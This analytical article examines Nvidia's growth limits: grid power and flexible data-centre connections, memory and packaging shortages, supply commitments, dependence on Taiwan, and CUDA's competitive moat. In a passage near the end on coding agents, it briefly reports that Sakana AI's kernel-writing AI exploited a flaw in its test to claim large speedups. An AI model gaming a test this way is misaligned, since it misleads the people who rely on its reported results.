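American regulators have accepted much of Huang's third idea in principle. In October 2025 the Department of Energy proposed standard rules for connecting sites of 20 megawatts or more, as the law firm White & Case explains. Customers that agreed to cut back their power use or run their own generators would get a decision within 60 days, according to *FERC Order Unlocks New Rules for AI-Driven Demand* by Enchanted Rock, which sells such generators.

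On 18 June 2026 the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC), which regulates transmission between states, ordered six regional grid operators to justify their rules for large customers or reform them. The law firm Van Ness Feldman reports that FERC asked them to address, among other things, new services for flexible loads that reflect the "operational reality" that some customers are willing and able to limit their use. Foley's *FERC Issues Six Tailored "Show Cause" Orders to Accelerate Large Load Interconnection* points out that the orders did not change any rules by themselves.

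The Southwest Power Pool, which runs the grid in part of the central United States, has gone furthest. It has a process designed to decide on large connections within 90 days. In June FERC also approved a service that gives large customers transmission with weaker guarantees for up to seven years while the operator upgrades the network, according to Orrick's *FERC Show Cause Orders Signal Broad Reform to Large Load Interconnection Policies* (2026). This service is very close to what Huang asked utilities to offer.

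PJM, which serves 13 states and Washington, DC, has had more trouble. Its area includes Northern Virginia, the world's largest cluster of data centres. Howland (2026) reports in *PJM files backstop auction plan at FERC to meet capacity shortfall* that PJM says demand from data centres could grow by 70 gigawatts by 2038. By the Duke estimate, PJM could take about 18 gigawatts of flexible load, only about a quarter of that growth, if the new sites gave up 0.5 percent of their energy.

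In December 2025, FERC told PJM to write new rules for data centres beside power plants. Troutman Energy Report (2026) explains that PJM's existing rules offered no service for such customers if they were willing to limit how much power they took from the grid. PJM then proposed a broader plan that would let new data centres connect without bringing new power supply if they agreed to be the first to lose power in a shortage, according to Marcellus Drilling News' *Strike Two* (2026).

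FERC rejected most of that plan on 9 October 2026, saying the rules for cutting off data centres intruded on the states' authority and appeared to be discriminatory (Howland, 2026, *FERC rejects most of PJM's large load interconnection plan*). FERC has also denied a complaint from PJM's independent market monitor, who wanted PJM to have the authority to turn large customers away, according to RTO Insider. In November PJM proposed studying new power plants and large customers in a single one-year review, while other operators' filings gave more attention to flexible demand (Howland, 2026, *Grid operators file closely watched large load interconnection reforms at FERC*). Huang described the obstacle as contractual, but in PJM's case it was also a legal question of who may decide to cut a customer off.

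Texas has its own grid and mostly avoids that question. Under Senate Bill 6, a state law of June 2025, the grid operator must be able to cut demand at new sites of 75 megawatts or more in an emergency before it imposes blackouts on everyone else. The law also sets up a voluntary programme that pays large customers to use less, but it doesn't promise flexible data centres a faster connection.

Some European rules go further than the American ones. The Dutch grid company TenneT sells large customers cheaper contracts that guarantee power for only 85 percent of the hours in a year. Ireland, where data centres use more than a fifth of the electricity, decided in December 2025 that new ones must provide generators or batteries that can meet their full demand. A new Irish site could therefore leave the grid entirely when the grid is most strained, while a site following Huang's 80 percent proposal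 would still draw power from it.

### Colossus and its gas turbines

Soon after explaining his proposal, Huang praised Colossus, a data centre that got its power in a very different way. Musk's company xAI built it in Memphis, Tennessee, in 122 days in 2024. Huang credited Musk's habit of asking whether each step is necessary, has to be done this way and has to take so long. He said Musk goes wherever the problem is, and that his urgency makes suppliers put his project first. Fridman recalled watching Musk and an engineer go through the steps of plugging cables into a rack, looking for ways to prevent mistakes.

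Neither Fridman nor Huang mentioned Colossus's electricity supply. xAI saved time by moving into an empty appliance factory, but the local grid could not immediately supply enough power for 100,000 GPUs. The company brought in gas turbines on trailers and used Tesla batteries to smooth the swings in power demand from training. Colossus had grown to about 200,000 GPUs by the time Fridman described it to Huang.

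The turbines emit nitrogen oxides, and they stood near neighbourhoods that already had polluted air. In spring 2025 the Southern Environmental Law Center counted 35 of them in aerial photographs, with a combined capacity of about 420 megawatts. xAI had no air permit for any of them. Local officials had treated them as temporary equipment that could run for up to 364 days without one, which the centre said was illegal. In June the NAACP, a civil-rights organisation, said it intended to sue. The county health department granted a permit for 15 turbines in July. The dispute later spread to Southaven, just across the border in Mississippi, where xAI installed more turbines for its next site, Colossus 2.

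By September 2026 Colossus 2 was the largest AI data centre in operation, with an estimated 946 megawatts of power for its computers, according to Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026*. xAI showed that a company with enough money can get around the queue for grid power, and Huang is right that most builders could learn from its speed. But xAI was fast partly because it started the turbines before the permits were settled, and some of the harm fell on the neighbours. Huang's proposal would be better for them, since a data centre would burn fuel on site for only a few hours a year, if at all.

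### Power as the bottleneck for 2027

In March Huang called power "a concern, but it's not the only concern". By October he was more worried, telling the BG2 podcast that land, power, buildings and construction workers would be the biggest bottleneck in 2027, 虎嗅网 reports. Clark Tang, one of the hosts, cited estimates that customers had announced plans for about 50 gigawatts of chips but would have sites for only 35 to 40. Huang answered that a power shortage helps Nvidia, because buyers with a fixed supply choose the chips that produce the most tokens per watt. That may raise Nvidia's market share, but the shortage would still limit how many chips customers can switch on.

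The International Energy Agency reached a similar conclusion in its World Energy Outlook in November. It expects the world's data centres to use 1,000 terawatt-hours a year by 2030, about double the 485 they used in 2025, and AI sites to cause about three quarters of the increase. Asianet Newsable's *IEA Sees $4 Trillion In Data Center-Related Investment By 2030* (2026) reports that planned projects in Texas, Northern Virginia, Denmark and Finland far exceed what the local grids can now support. The agency expects some will never be built.

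The agency's forecast is hard to reconcile with the industry's plans. SemiAnalysis expects 43 gigawatts of new AI capacity in 2027 and another 40 in 2028. Running at an average of 70 percent of full power, those sites would use about 510 terawatt-hours a year, nearly all the increase the agency expects by 2030. Either the forecast is too low or many of the sites will open late.

Forecasts from utilities are uncertain too. PJM had planned an emergency purchase of 6,800 megawatts of generating capacity to serve data centres. Analysts whom Howland (2026) cites in *PJM's revised data center backstop procurement plan reduces utility risks* say it may now need as little as 630, because utilities lowered their estimates of demand from large customers. Developers often apply for power in several places and build in only one, so connection queues overstate demand. With flexible connections, a utility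 can serve a new site now and see whether the demand lasts before paying for new plants and lines.

The gap of 10 to 15 gigawatts that Tang described is at most a fifth of the 76 gigawatts in the smallest Duke case. Flexible contracts could close much of that gap if the spare power is near the planned sites and the data centres can stop drawing grid power when the grid is most strained. The contracts would not ease the shortage of electricians, or the shortages of power equipment, memory and chip packaging that the International Energy Agency also lists.

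## The supply chain: memory, chip packaging and ready-built racks

When Fridman asked how much bottlenecks at the machine maker ASML, the chipmaker TSMC and the memory maker SK Hynix kept him up at night, Huang said "All the time," according to the Lex Fridman Podcast transcript. He later explained that he can sleep because he does everything necessary and has "checked it off". But about eight minutes after his first answer, he said he didn't worry about bottlenecks at his suppliers.

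Huang says a Vera Rubin rack contains 1.3 to 1.5 million components from about 200 suppliers. Most of the components are presumably simple parts such as capacitors, which many factories can make. Output depends mainly on a few parts that are very hard to make: the processors, the memory, and the packages that hold both.

### From the wafer to the processor

TSMC makes processors on wafers, which are discs of silicon 300 millimetres across. A lithography machine projects a pattern onto a light-sensitive coating, and chemicals then etch the silicon or add material where the pattern allows it. TSMC repeats this for dozens of layers. The finest layers need light with a wavelength of 13.5 nanometres, and only the Dutch company ASML makes machines that produce it. A laser hits droplets of molten tin 50,000 times a second, and the hot tin gives off the light. ASML delivers about 50 of these machines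 a year, at roughly $200 million or more each. Fridman brought up ASML several times, but Huang didn't discuss it.

The machine can expose an area of at most 26 by 33 millimetres at once, which limits the size of a single chip. Nvidia therefore puts two large chips side by side in each Rubin GPU.

Huang thinks people are wrong to assume that technology is TSMC's only strength. He also admires how it delivers wafers on time while handling constantly changing orders from hundreds of companies. In 2013 he turned down an offer from its founder, Morris Chang, to become chief executive. According to 虎嗅网, Huang told the BG2 podcast in October 2026 that TSMC makes all of Nvidia's wafers because no other company has the scale, flexibility and range of technology he needs to plan five years ahead. He must have been excluding the Groq chips, which Samsung makes.

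### High-bandwidth memory

Computers keep the data they are working on in DRAM, a type of memory that stores each bit as a tiny electric charge. An ordinary DRAM module sends data to the processor over 64 wires. High-bandwidth memory (HBM) uses the same kind of storage but stacks the chips on top of one another and places the stack right beside the processor, where there is room for far more wires. The newest type, HBM4, has 2,048 per stack:

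speed of a stack = number of wires × bits per second on each wire / 8

At 9.4 billion bits per second on each wire, a stack delivers 2.4 terabytes per second (a byte is eight bits), and the eight stacks in a Rubin GPU deliver 19.2 terabytes per second. The faster memory that Nvidia first announced would have needed 10.7 billion bits per second on each wire. Nvidia may have accepted slower memory because suppliers couldn't make enough stacks at the higher speed.

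Each of Rubin's stacks holds 36 gigabytes in 12 layers. To build one, the manufacturer etches thousands of vertical holes through each chip, fills them with copper, grinds the wafer thinner than a human hair and bonds the layers together. Small losses add up with each layer, so if each had a 99 percent chance of being good (an illustrative figure), only 89 percent of 12-layer stacks and 85 percent of 16-layer stacks would work.

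HBM also takes up much more silicon than ordinary memory. SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make nearly all of it, and Micron has estimated that HBM needs about three times as many wafers for the same number of bits. At that ratio, the 20.7 terabytes of HBM in one Vera Rubin rack use wafers that could have supplied memory for nearly 3,900 laptops with 16 gigabytes each.

The rack's CPUs have up to 54 terabytes of LPDDR, a low-power memory first made for phones. That equals the memory in 4,500 phones with 12 gigabytes each. Nvidia therefore competes with phone makers for both the memory and the wafers that could be used to make it.

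Memory makers can switch some production lines from one kind of memory to another, but they need new factories to make more of everything, and those take two years or more to build. They are also wary of building too many, because memory prices have always risen and fallen sharply, and a factory ordered during a shortage may open during a glut.

### Packaging and substrates

Connecting eight memory stacks to the GPU's processors takes 16,384 data wires, 2,048 per stack, which is far too many for an ordinary circuit board. TSMC solves this with a packaging method called CoWoS, short for "chip on wafer on substrate". TSMC mounts the processors and memory stacks on an interposer, a thin layer with extremely fine wiring, and then attaches the interposer to a substrate. The substrate is a small, dense circuit board that spreads the connections out to join the computer's much coarser wiring.

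Interposers are large, and TSMC makes them on round wafers. Suppose a GPU needs an interposer about 65 millimetres square, five times the area of the largest single chip. Only 12 would fit on a wafer, compared with about 60 of the processor chips, and more than a quarter of the wafer would be wasted around the curved edge. So when Nvidia makes its packages bigger, TSMC needs more packaging equipment even if the number of GPUs stays the same.

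Huang told BG2 that substrates had become a serious problem because bigger packages warp and the substrate's organic materials make it hard to achieve the necessary precision. Heat causes this because silicon and the substrate expand by different amounts. When the factory warms the parts by 200 degrees to solder them, a piece of silicon 65 millimetres wide grows by about 0.03 millimetres and the substrate under it by about 0.2. The metal contacts that join them are only around 0.15 millimetres apart. A bad joint at this stage can ruin two expensive processors and eight good memory stacks.

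In November 2026 Nvidia announced that the Taiwanese company Kinsus would expand the substrate capacity it reserves for Nvidia to more than 3.5 times its current level. Production should start in the second half of 2027, but the full capacity won't be ready until the third quarter of 2028. Samsung Electro-Mechanics will also supply more substrates, and the packaging companies Amkor and SPIL will add capacity alongside TSMC's.

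### How Huang persuades suppliers

Huang said several hundred chief executives of companies that supply Nvidia or build with its products had attended his March keynote. He wanted them to hear about Nvidia's growth so they could decide how much to invest. When he visits suppliers to ask for investment, he draws pictures and answers their questions, and he said they know what to do by the time he is done.

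Huang's best example is memory. About three years before the interview, he said, he told the heads of several DRAM companies that high-bandwidth memory (HBM) would become a mainstream product for data centres. HBM was then rare even in supercomputers. The prediction "sounded ridiculous", but several of them believed him and invested. He also asked them to adapt phone memory for data centres. The makers of both kinds of memory later had record years.

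Huang's story is more impressive than he made it sound, because he was asking memory makers to invest billions in 2023, when the industry was in a deep slump and Micron lost $5.8 billion in its financial year. But the ideas were older than he implied. The GPUs in Nvidia's DGX-1 used HBM in 2016, and Nvidia announced a CPU with phone-type memory in 2021. Memory makers could also see orders for AI chips rising after ChatGPT's release in November 2022. Huang probably made them act sooner and on a larger scale, but they had other reasons to build.

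Michael Parekh also describes Huang's personal role as important. In *AI: The World Without the Kingmaker* (2026), he wrote that Huang had locked up the world's supply of memory and chips "CEO to CEO". Parekh was commenting on Huang's career in a newsletter published three days after Huang's resignation, so this isn't an inside account of the negotiations.

Huang told Fridman that suppliers invest because they trust him. They also invest because Nvidia promises to buy. Its *Q4FY26 CFO Commentary*, covering the quarter that ended two months before the interview, lists $95.2 billion in supply-related commitments. A supplier can borrow money for a new factory much more easily with a large guaranteed order than on trust alone.

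The same doubt applies to his remark that "we don't have a contract" with TSMC after three decades and "tens, hundreds of billions of dollars" of business. He may have meant that no long-term agreement governs the whole relationship. Nvidia must still order particular wafers, and such orders normally bind both sides. Its November announcement lists TSMC among the companies with which it is expanding its commitments, but doesn't describe the terms.

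### Racks that leave the factory as finished computers

Data centres used to receive Nvidia's supercomputers in parts, and technicians connected them on site. Huang said this is impossible with 72 tightly packed GPUs, so manufacturers such as Foxconn now assemble and test each rack before shipping it.

A rack with so many parts needs thorough testing. If each of 1.3 million components had a one in a million chance of being faulty, racks would average 1.3 faults, and about 73 percent would have at least one. Technicians can find and replace a bad part far more easily in a factory than in a crowded data centre. When the tested rack arrives, the customer mainly has to connect power, coolant and the network. Large cloud companies put Vera Rubin into service in about a month, half the time Grace Blackwell had needed, according to *What we learned from Nvidia's first earnings call without Jensen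 Huang* (Kerravala, 2026). Fewer cables and more experienced staff probably helped too.

The factories now need the power and cooling of a large data centre. Huang gave Fridman an example that doesn't work as he said it. He imagined 50 gigawatts of supercomputers that take a week to manufacture, and concluded that the factories would need one gigawatt. If they made and tested all 50 gigawatts in the same week, they would need 50. He must have meant 50 gigawatts a year, with each rack on test for a week:

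power needed in the factories = 50 gigawatts per year × 1/52 of a year ≈ 1 gigawatt

At 227 kilowatts each, more than 4,000 racks would be on test at any time. Cutting the test to two days would reduce the power needed to about 0.3 gigawatts. A week of testing at full power uses 38 megawatt-hours per rack, which costs a few thousand dollars, a small amount for a machine that sells for $4 million. Getting such a large grid connection for a factory is the hard part.

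### Two hundred pods a week

"We're probably gonna have to crank out about 200 of these pods a week," Huang told Fridman, without giving a date. Since 16 of a pod's 40 racks are NVL72s, that would require:

| Needed for 200 pods | Per week | Per year |
|---|---|---|
| NVL72 racks | 3,200 | 166,000 |
| Rubin GPUs | 230,000 | 12 million |
| HBM stacks | 1.8 million | 96 million |
| Phone-type memory | 173,000 TB | 9 million TB |
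| Maximum power of the racks | 0.7 GW | 38 GW |

The last two rows cover only the NVL72s, and the pod's other racks would add to those totals. Even without those racks, the 9 million terabytes of phone memory would be enough for 750 million phones with 12 gigabytes each. People buy about 1.2 billion phones a year, many with less memory than that. The 38 gigawatts would be most of the 43 gigawatts that SemiAnalysis expects the whole AI industry to add in 2027.

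Nvidia was still far from this rate in the autumn of 2026. It doesn't publish the number of GPUs it ships, but we can make a rough estimate from its revenue. At $4 million a rack, the $20 billion of Vera Rubin sales in the quarter to October comes to 5,000 racks, or about 385 a week, 12 percent of what Huang's forecast requires. This was the first quarter of large Vera Rubin shipments, and Nvidia was still selling many Blackwell machines. But even if the quarter's entire data-centre revenue, which Nvidia puts at $107.6 billion, had come from Vera Rubin racks, Nvidia would have shipped only about 2,070 a week.

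At the same price, 3,200 racks a week would cost about $166 billion a quarter. Nvidia forecast total revenue of $130 billion for the quarter ending in January 2027, and growth of about 75 percent in the following financial year. Nvidia could therefore come close to 200 pods a week in 2027 or 2028 if customers can find sites for them. Huang's number looks like a reasonable estimate of the output Nvidia was preparing for, but not of what it could make at the time of the interview.

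By October Huang seems to have been using a higher figure. The summary at the top of 虎嗅网's account of the BG2 interview puts Nvidia's shipments at about 20 million GPUs a year, half of them for businesses, without explaining how he counted them. He has sometimes counted the two large chips in each GPU separately. If he did so here, 20 million would mean 10 million complete GPUs, fewer than the 12 million in his March forecast. The figure might also include cheaper workstation GPUs. It is very unlikely to mean 20 million complete Rubin GPUs. At about $56,000 each, based on a GPU's share of the price of a rack, those would cost $1.1 trillion, well over twice Nvidia's annualized revenue at the time.

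### Shortages, higher prices and $390 billion in commitments

Nvidia's suppliers delivered what it needed to launch Vera Rubin on time. In August Nvidia said the product was in full production, and its sales grew faster than those of any earlier Nvidia product. If Huang meant only that his suppliers would keep their promises, he was largely right not to worry.

Supply still fell short of what Nvidia's customers wanted. In October Huang told BG2 that everything was in short supply, including optical networking parts. He said customers were getting far less than they needed and that the gap would be hard to close in the next few years. Nvidia had already said in August that it expected revenue to grow 70 percent in its next financial year while demand grew 100 percent, as Gerut (2026) reports in *Nvidia gave its first-ever year-ahead forecast*. Even if supply and demand started out equal, supply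 would meet only 85 percent of demand after that growth. In November Nvidia raised its revenue growth forecast to 75 percent, partly because it had secured more parts, but said that demand for its CPUs far exceeded supply, according to Cailian Press' Chinese account of the earnings call.

Nvidia dealt with the shortage by promising to buy much more, much further ahead. Its supply commitments at the end of each quarter grew as follows:

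| Quarter ending | Supply commitments |
|---|---|
| October 2025 | $50.3 billion |
| January 2026 | $95.2 billion |
| July 2026 | $279 billion |
| October 2026 | $390 billion |

The first figure comes from a company filing that Boardroom Alpha reproduces. *엔비디아, 공급망 확보 약정 386조원* (정, 2026) reports that the July total consisted mostly of long-term contracts with Samsung, SK Hynix and Micron. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia revenue tops $96 billion as memory commitments soar to $160 billion* puts memory at $160 billion, or 57 percent of the July total. Memory also made up most of the $111 billion that Nvidia added to its commitments over the next three months, according to *Nvidia's $390 Billion Memory Stockpile Deepens Apple's Margin Crisis* (Scott, 2026). That headline is misleading because the $390 billion also covers other parts and consists of purchase commitments, not inventory.

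About $203 billion of the commitments falls in the financial year that ends in January 2028, or about $51 billion a quarter. The goods Nvidia sold in the latest quarter cost it about $29 billion. The increase almost exactly matches the 75 percent revenue growth Nvidia expects, so the commitments look like a purchasing plan for that forecast rather than hoarding. However, they leave Nvidia little room for sales to fall short of the forecast.

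Other buyers of memory have suffered more than Nvidia. Apple's gross margin, the share of revenue left after the cost of making its products, fell from 50.1 percent in the June quarter to 47.9 percent in September, and the company expected 45 to 46 percent in December. Tim Cook, its outgoing chief executive, called the situation "a 100-year flood on the memory pricing". Apple raised the price of its iPhone Pro models by $100, which covered only part of the added cost. HP sold 16 percent fewer PCs in its latest quarter. Micron, which makes memory, expected to benefit, and analysts thought its revenue would more than double to $276 billion after tripling the year before. Nvidia caused only part of the rise in memory prices, since other AI companies and cloud providers also buy a great deal of memory, but Scott expects Nvidia's purchases to keep the pressure on Apple until at least 2028.

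Nvidia is paying more as well. It expected its gross margin to fall from 74.9 percent to between 71 and 72 percent in the quarter ending in January, and to recover only slightly in the following year. At 71.5 percent, each $100 of sales costs Nvidia $28.50 in parts and manufacturing, up from $25.10. Shilov reports that rising costs led Nvidia to revise its prices for the next financial year, so customers may pay part of the increase. This works against Huang's promise of ever cheaper tokens, although better machines can easily outweigh a rise of this size.

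If demand drops, Nvidia may have to pay for parts it can't use. In April 2025, when the US government began to require a licence for selling the H20, a chip Nvidia had designed for China, the company took a $4.5 billion charge for unsold stock and purchase obligations. Losing a tenth of its present commitments would cost $39 billion, about half of its operating profit in the latest quarter. Nvidia could comfortably survive that, but the loss could be much larger in a real slump, since its agreements run to the end of the decade and prices for memory and chips would probably fall together.

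### Dependence on Taiwan

Huang said he trusts TSMC enough "to put my company on top of them". TSMC does most of its advanced manufacturing in Taiwan, which China claims as its territory. A war or blockade could stop deliveries for months or years. Taiwan also imports nearly all of its fuel, including the gas that generates much of its electricity. Earthquakes are a smaller but more frequent danger. At the latest quarter's rate, a three-month halt in Nvidia's shipments would delay about $108 billion of data-centre sales.

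Memory production is less concentrated in Taiwan. SK Hynix and Samsung make most of their memory in South Korea, though Micron makes a large share of its DRAM in Taiwan. But a GPU needs both processors and memory, so Korean HBM would be of little use without chips from TSMC.

Some of the work is moving out of Taiwan. TSMC produced its first Blackwell wafer in Arizona in October 2025, but had to send such wafers to Taiwan for packaging. Amkor is building a packaging plant nearby, which it planned to open in 2028. Foxconn can assemble racks in many countries, because assembly plants are much easier to build than chip factories. But Nvidia's agreement with Kinsus will add substrate capacity in Taoyuan, in northern Taiwan, so at least one of Nvidia's efforts to relieve a shortage also increases its dependence on the island.

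Using a second chipmaker would make Nvidia safer, but Nvidia would have to redesign its processors for that company's manufacturing process, which takes years and is expensive. Huang clearly thinks TSMC's reliability is worth the risk of depending on one chipmaker. His customers couldn't easily avoid that risk by buying elsewhere, because TSMC also makes AMD's and Google's main AI chips.

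## CUDA and Nvidia's installed base

Huang told Fridman that Nvidia's biggest "moat", or protection from competitors, is the installed base of CUDA, meaning all the machines already in use that can run CUDA software. If someone brought out a rival "GUDA or TUDA", he said, it "wouldn't make any difference at all", according to the Lex Fridman Podcast transcript. Good suppliers alone can't explain why most buyers of AI chips choose Nvidia, because AMD and Google also use TSMC's factories.

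### What CUDA does

CUDA lets programmers use a GPU for work other than graphics. To brighten a photo with 12 million pixels, an ordinary CPU program works through the pixels a few at a time. With CUDA, the programmer writes a short function, called a kernel, that brightens one pixel, and has the GPU run it 12 million times. Each run, called a thread, has its own number, which determines the pixel it works on. The GPU runs many thousands of threads at once and starts new ones as others finish.

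The programmer doesn't have to know which GPU the customer owns. CUDA's compiler turns the kernel into intermediate code, and the driver, the software that controls the GPU, turns that code into instructions for the customer's chip. An old program can therefore run on a new GPU, usually faster.

Most AI developers use a toolkit such as PyTorch and never write a kernel themselves. The toolkit relies on Nvidia's libraries of ready-made kernels for jobs like multiplying large tables of numbers. Huang told Stratechery that algorithms written for CPUs work badly on GPUs, so Nvidia had to learn each application and rewrite its algorithms. He said the rewritten versions could be 10, 50 or even 100 times faster. Nvidia has repeated this work for many industries, and a competitor would have to match the libraries as well as the chip.

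### From game graphics to general computing

Nvidia began with accelerators, chips that do one job very well. Huang said such a specialised chip has a small market, which limits what the company can spend on research. But a chip that does everything loses the advantage of being specialised. He described Nvidia's history as a series of small steps that avoided both problems.

The first step was the programmable shader, which Nvidia introduced with the GeForce 3 in 2001. A shader is a small program that calculates how part of a picture should look. Before the GeForce 3, game developers could only combine effects that Nvidia had built into the chip.

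The second was 32-bit arithmetic. Eight bits give 256 levels of red, green or blue, enough for most pictures but too few for simulating the weather. A 32-bit number has about seven significant digits and covers a very wide range. From 2003, Nvidia's shaders could use these numbers in the same format as CPUs, and Huang said this was when scientists discovered the GPU. He called the arithmetic compatible with the IEEE standard, but the early chips didn't follow all the standard's rules on rounding and very small numbers, and Nvidia didn't fully comply until 2010.

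Huang's third step was Cg, short for "C for graphics", which let programmers write shaders in a language similar to C. Cg actually came out in 2002, a few months before the first GeForce with 32-bit shaders. Scientists still had to set up their calculations as drawing tasks. They stored their numbers as the colours of an image, made the GPU draw a rectangle, and read the answer from the pixels. Ian Buck and others at Stanford University wrote Brook, a language that handled these steps for the programmer. Buck joined Nvidia in 2004 and led the work on CUDA, which Nvidia announced in November 2006.

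Nvidia was already selling millions of GeForce cards a year, so it put CUDA on every new one, whether or not the buyer had any use for it, instead of keeping it for expensive scientific machines. Huang said many researchers played games and built their own PCs, so they already had the hardware. Nvidia also taught classes and published books.

The best-known result of the decision came in 2012, when Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton at the University of Toronto used CUDA to train AlexNet, a model that recognised photographs. They trained it on two GeForce gaming cards that had cost about $500 each when new. AlexNet had an error rate of 15 percent in a contest where the runner-up's was 26 percent, and it started the boom in deep learning.

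### What CUDA cost Nvidia

Huang told Fridman that Nvidia had a gross margin of 35 percent and that CUDA raised its costs by 50 percent. Gamers wouldn't pay more for a feature they didn't use. On a card that sold for $100, the sum is:

$65 × 1.5 = $97.50

The gross profit drops from $35 to $2.50, and Nvidia still has to pay its engineers from it. Huang said CUDA "completely consumed" the company's gross profit. He recalled that Nvidia's value fell from about $6–8 billion to about $1.5 billion.

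Nvidia's annual reports don't support this version.

| Financial year ending | Revenue | Gross margin | Net profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 2007 | $3.07 billion | 42.4% | $449 million |
| January 2008 | $4.10 billion | 45.6% | $798 million |
| January 2009 | $3.42 billion | 34.3% | −$30 million |
| January 2010 | $3.33 billion | 35.4% | −$68 million |

Nvidia's margin was well above 35 percent when CUDA came out, and it rose during the following year. If CUDA had added 50 percent to the cost of everything Nvidia sold that year, the margin without CUDA would have been 64 percent, far higher than it had ever been. Huang may have been thinking of one expensive card, or of an early estimate he gave the board.

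The profits did collapse in 2008, but Nvidia had other problems. Some of its laptop chips failed because of weak packaging materials, and that summer it took a $196 million charge for repairs and replacements. Without that charge, the year's margin would have been about 40 percent. AMD's launch of cheaper graphics cards also forced Nvidia to cut its prices. Nvidia's share price fell about 30 percent in one day in July, after it announced the defect and a weaker sales forecast, and the financial crisis then hit the whole market.

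Nvidia was worth about $12 billion when it announced CUDA, more than $20 billion in October 2007 and about $3 billion in November 2008. The fall was steeper than Huang remembered, but it started a year after CUDA's launch and stopped well above $1.5 billion. Nvidia's value had been at that level in 2002, after an earlier crash, and he may have confused the two crashes. Over the same 13 months, the Nasdaq lost more than half its value and AMD's shares fell about as far as Nvidia's, though AMD had debts from a large acquisition.

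The evidence better supports Huang's claim that Nvidia kept paying for CUDA through hard times. Its research spending rose from $553 million in the year of the launch to $909 million three years later, while revenue grew only 8 percent. Not all of that money went to CUDA, but a more cautious company would probably have cut its research budget. The share price didn't return to its 2007 peak until 2016, which fits his remark that the bet took a decade.

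### "Install base defines an architecture"

Huang thinks developers choose a platform mainly because many people use it. His example was x86, the instruction set of Intel's and AMD's PC processors. Engineers have complained for decades that it is clumsy. Companies such as Sun and MIPS designed cleaner alternatives, called RISC processors, but these never displaced x86 in PCs because customers wanted to keep using their existing software.

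The theory works less well outside the PC. Arm, another RISC design, is in nearly every phone. Intel tried hard to sell x86 chips for phones but failed, because phone apps were new and its huge installed base of PCs helped little. Apple began moving its Macs from x86 to Arm in 2020, using software that translated old programs. Nvidia's own Vera CPU is an Arm chip. An installed base protects a company much more when customers depend on old software than when they are writing new software.

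CUDA's history also fits the theory poorly. Huang mentioned OpenCL, a competing system that came out in December 2008, two years after CUDA. OpenCL programs could run on GPUs from AMD and Nvidia and on ordinary CPUs, so its potential installed base was larger than CUDA's. It still lost to CUDA, mainly because Nvidia offered better tools and libraries and kept improving them.

Huang seems to know this, because he gave Fridman two more reasons to choose CUDA. The first is that Nvidia releases new machines every year, so a developer's program gets faster without any work. He said that software on CUDA would be ten times better after a wait of "six months on average", the average time until the next yearly release. The tests of token costs showed that a tenfold gain is usually too much to expect from one generation. The second reason is trust that Nvidia will maintain CUDA "for as long as they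 shall live", so a company can safely spend years building on it.

As more developers use CUDA, they write more software for it. That software increases GPU sales, which pay for better GPUs and libraries, and these attract more developers. Huang said that several million developers use CUDA and that it reaches a few hundred million computers.

That second number overstates the advantage in AI. A gaming PC can't run a model with a trillion parameters, so a company that serves such a model cares about the GPUs in data centres. Nvidia also eventually stops supporting old chips. CUDA 13, released in August 2025, dropped several generations, including popular gaming cards from 2016. Gaming PCs now matter more for attracting new CUDA users. Huang called GeForce Nvidia's "number one marketing strategy", because teenagers learn Nvidia's name from games and later encounter CUDA at university.

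### Nvidia designs, others build and sell

The second advantage Huang cites is Nvidia's ecosystem. Nvidia develops its chips, networks and software together, so its design is vertically integrated. But its sales are "horizontally" open, because other companies put its technology into their own clouds, servers, cars, robots and satellites. "Nobody can buy anything from us," he said. This slightly exaggerates, since Nvidia sells some gaming cards directly, but it describes the data-centre business fairly well.

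Like Nvidia, Apple designs whole systems, but it sells them under its own name. Google designed its AI chips, called TPUs, for its own data centres and for many years only rented them out there, so a company that wrote software for TPUs was tied to Google's cloud. A company that writes for CUDA can move its software from Amazon's cloud to Microsoft's or to its own servers with very few changes. Other companies also sell Nvidia's technology in every industry, without Nvidia having to employ the salespeople.

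The openness has limits, since CUDA's libraries officially run only on Nvidia's GPUs. Google and Amazon, which are among Nvidia's best sales channels, also compete with it. They rent out Nvidia's machines alongside their own chips and can see which customers might be willing to switch.

### Customers large enough to switch

Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71 percent of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63 percent in early 2024. Google had the most, thanks to its own TPUs.

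Rewriting software is cheap for customers this big. Take an AI lab that spends $10 billion a year on computing. If it moves half its work to chips that are 20 percent cheaper, it saves $1 billion a year, enough to pay 2,000 engineers $500,000 each. A start-up that spends $1 million would save $100,000 the same way, too little to pay one of those engineers. The big lab also has less to rewrite, because most of its computing goes into a few models with similar layers. It doesn't need the thousands of other programs that make CUDA valuable to universities and manufacturers.

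Several of Nvidia's largest customers have already started to move some of their work to other chips. SemiAnalysis reported that Anthropic committed to more than one million of Google's TPUs, buying about 400,000 and renting the rest, and uses them mainly for training. Anthropic is also a major user of Amazon's Trainium chips. In October 2025, OpenAI agreed to buy six gigawatts of AMD's GPUs and to develop its own chip with Broadcom, which also helps Google make TPUs. According to Parekh, OpenAI said a year later that it planned to buy TPUs too, and Oracle became the first big cloud company besides Google to offer them. He adds that about $400 billion of Anthropic's computing commitments are tied to TPUs.

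Rival chipmakers face some of the same shortages as Nvidia. Broadcom's chief executive, Hock Tan, told analysts in September that "we can ship significantly more" but he wasn't sure customers could put the chips to work in time (Millward, 2026, *Broadcom Q3 Results*). If every supplier is short of parts and every customer is short of sites, Nvidia can lose orders to Google and still sell all it makes.

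AI may also lower the cost of switching from CUDA for smaller companies. Coding agents are well suited to porting programs because they can run the original and the new version on the same data, compare the answers and measure the speed. For about ten years AMD has offered a tool that translates CUDA code automatically, so the difficult part is making the translated program fast. A kernel that Nvidia's engineers tuned for one chip's memory may run slowly on another chip. Agents can try hundreds of variations overnight, but somebody must check them carefully. In February 2025 the Japanese company Sakana AI announced large speedups from an AI that wrote CUDA kernels, then found that the AI had exploited a flaw in the test. Coding agents have improved a great deal since then.

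Agents can help Nvidia too. They have far more public CUDA code than Trainium code to learn from, and Nvidia can use them to write libraries faster. But Nvidia's lead consists largely of years of programmers' work, so anything that makes programming easier should help its competitors more.

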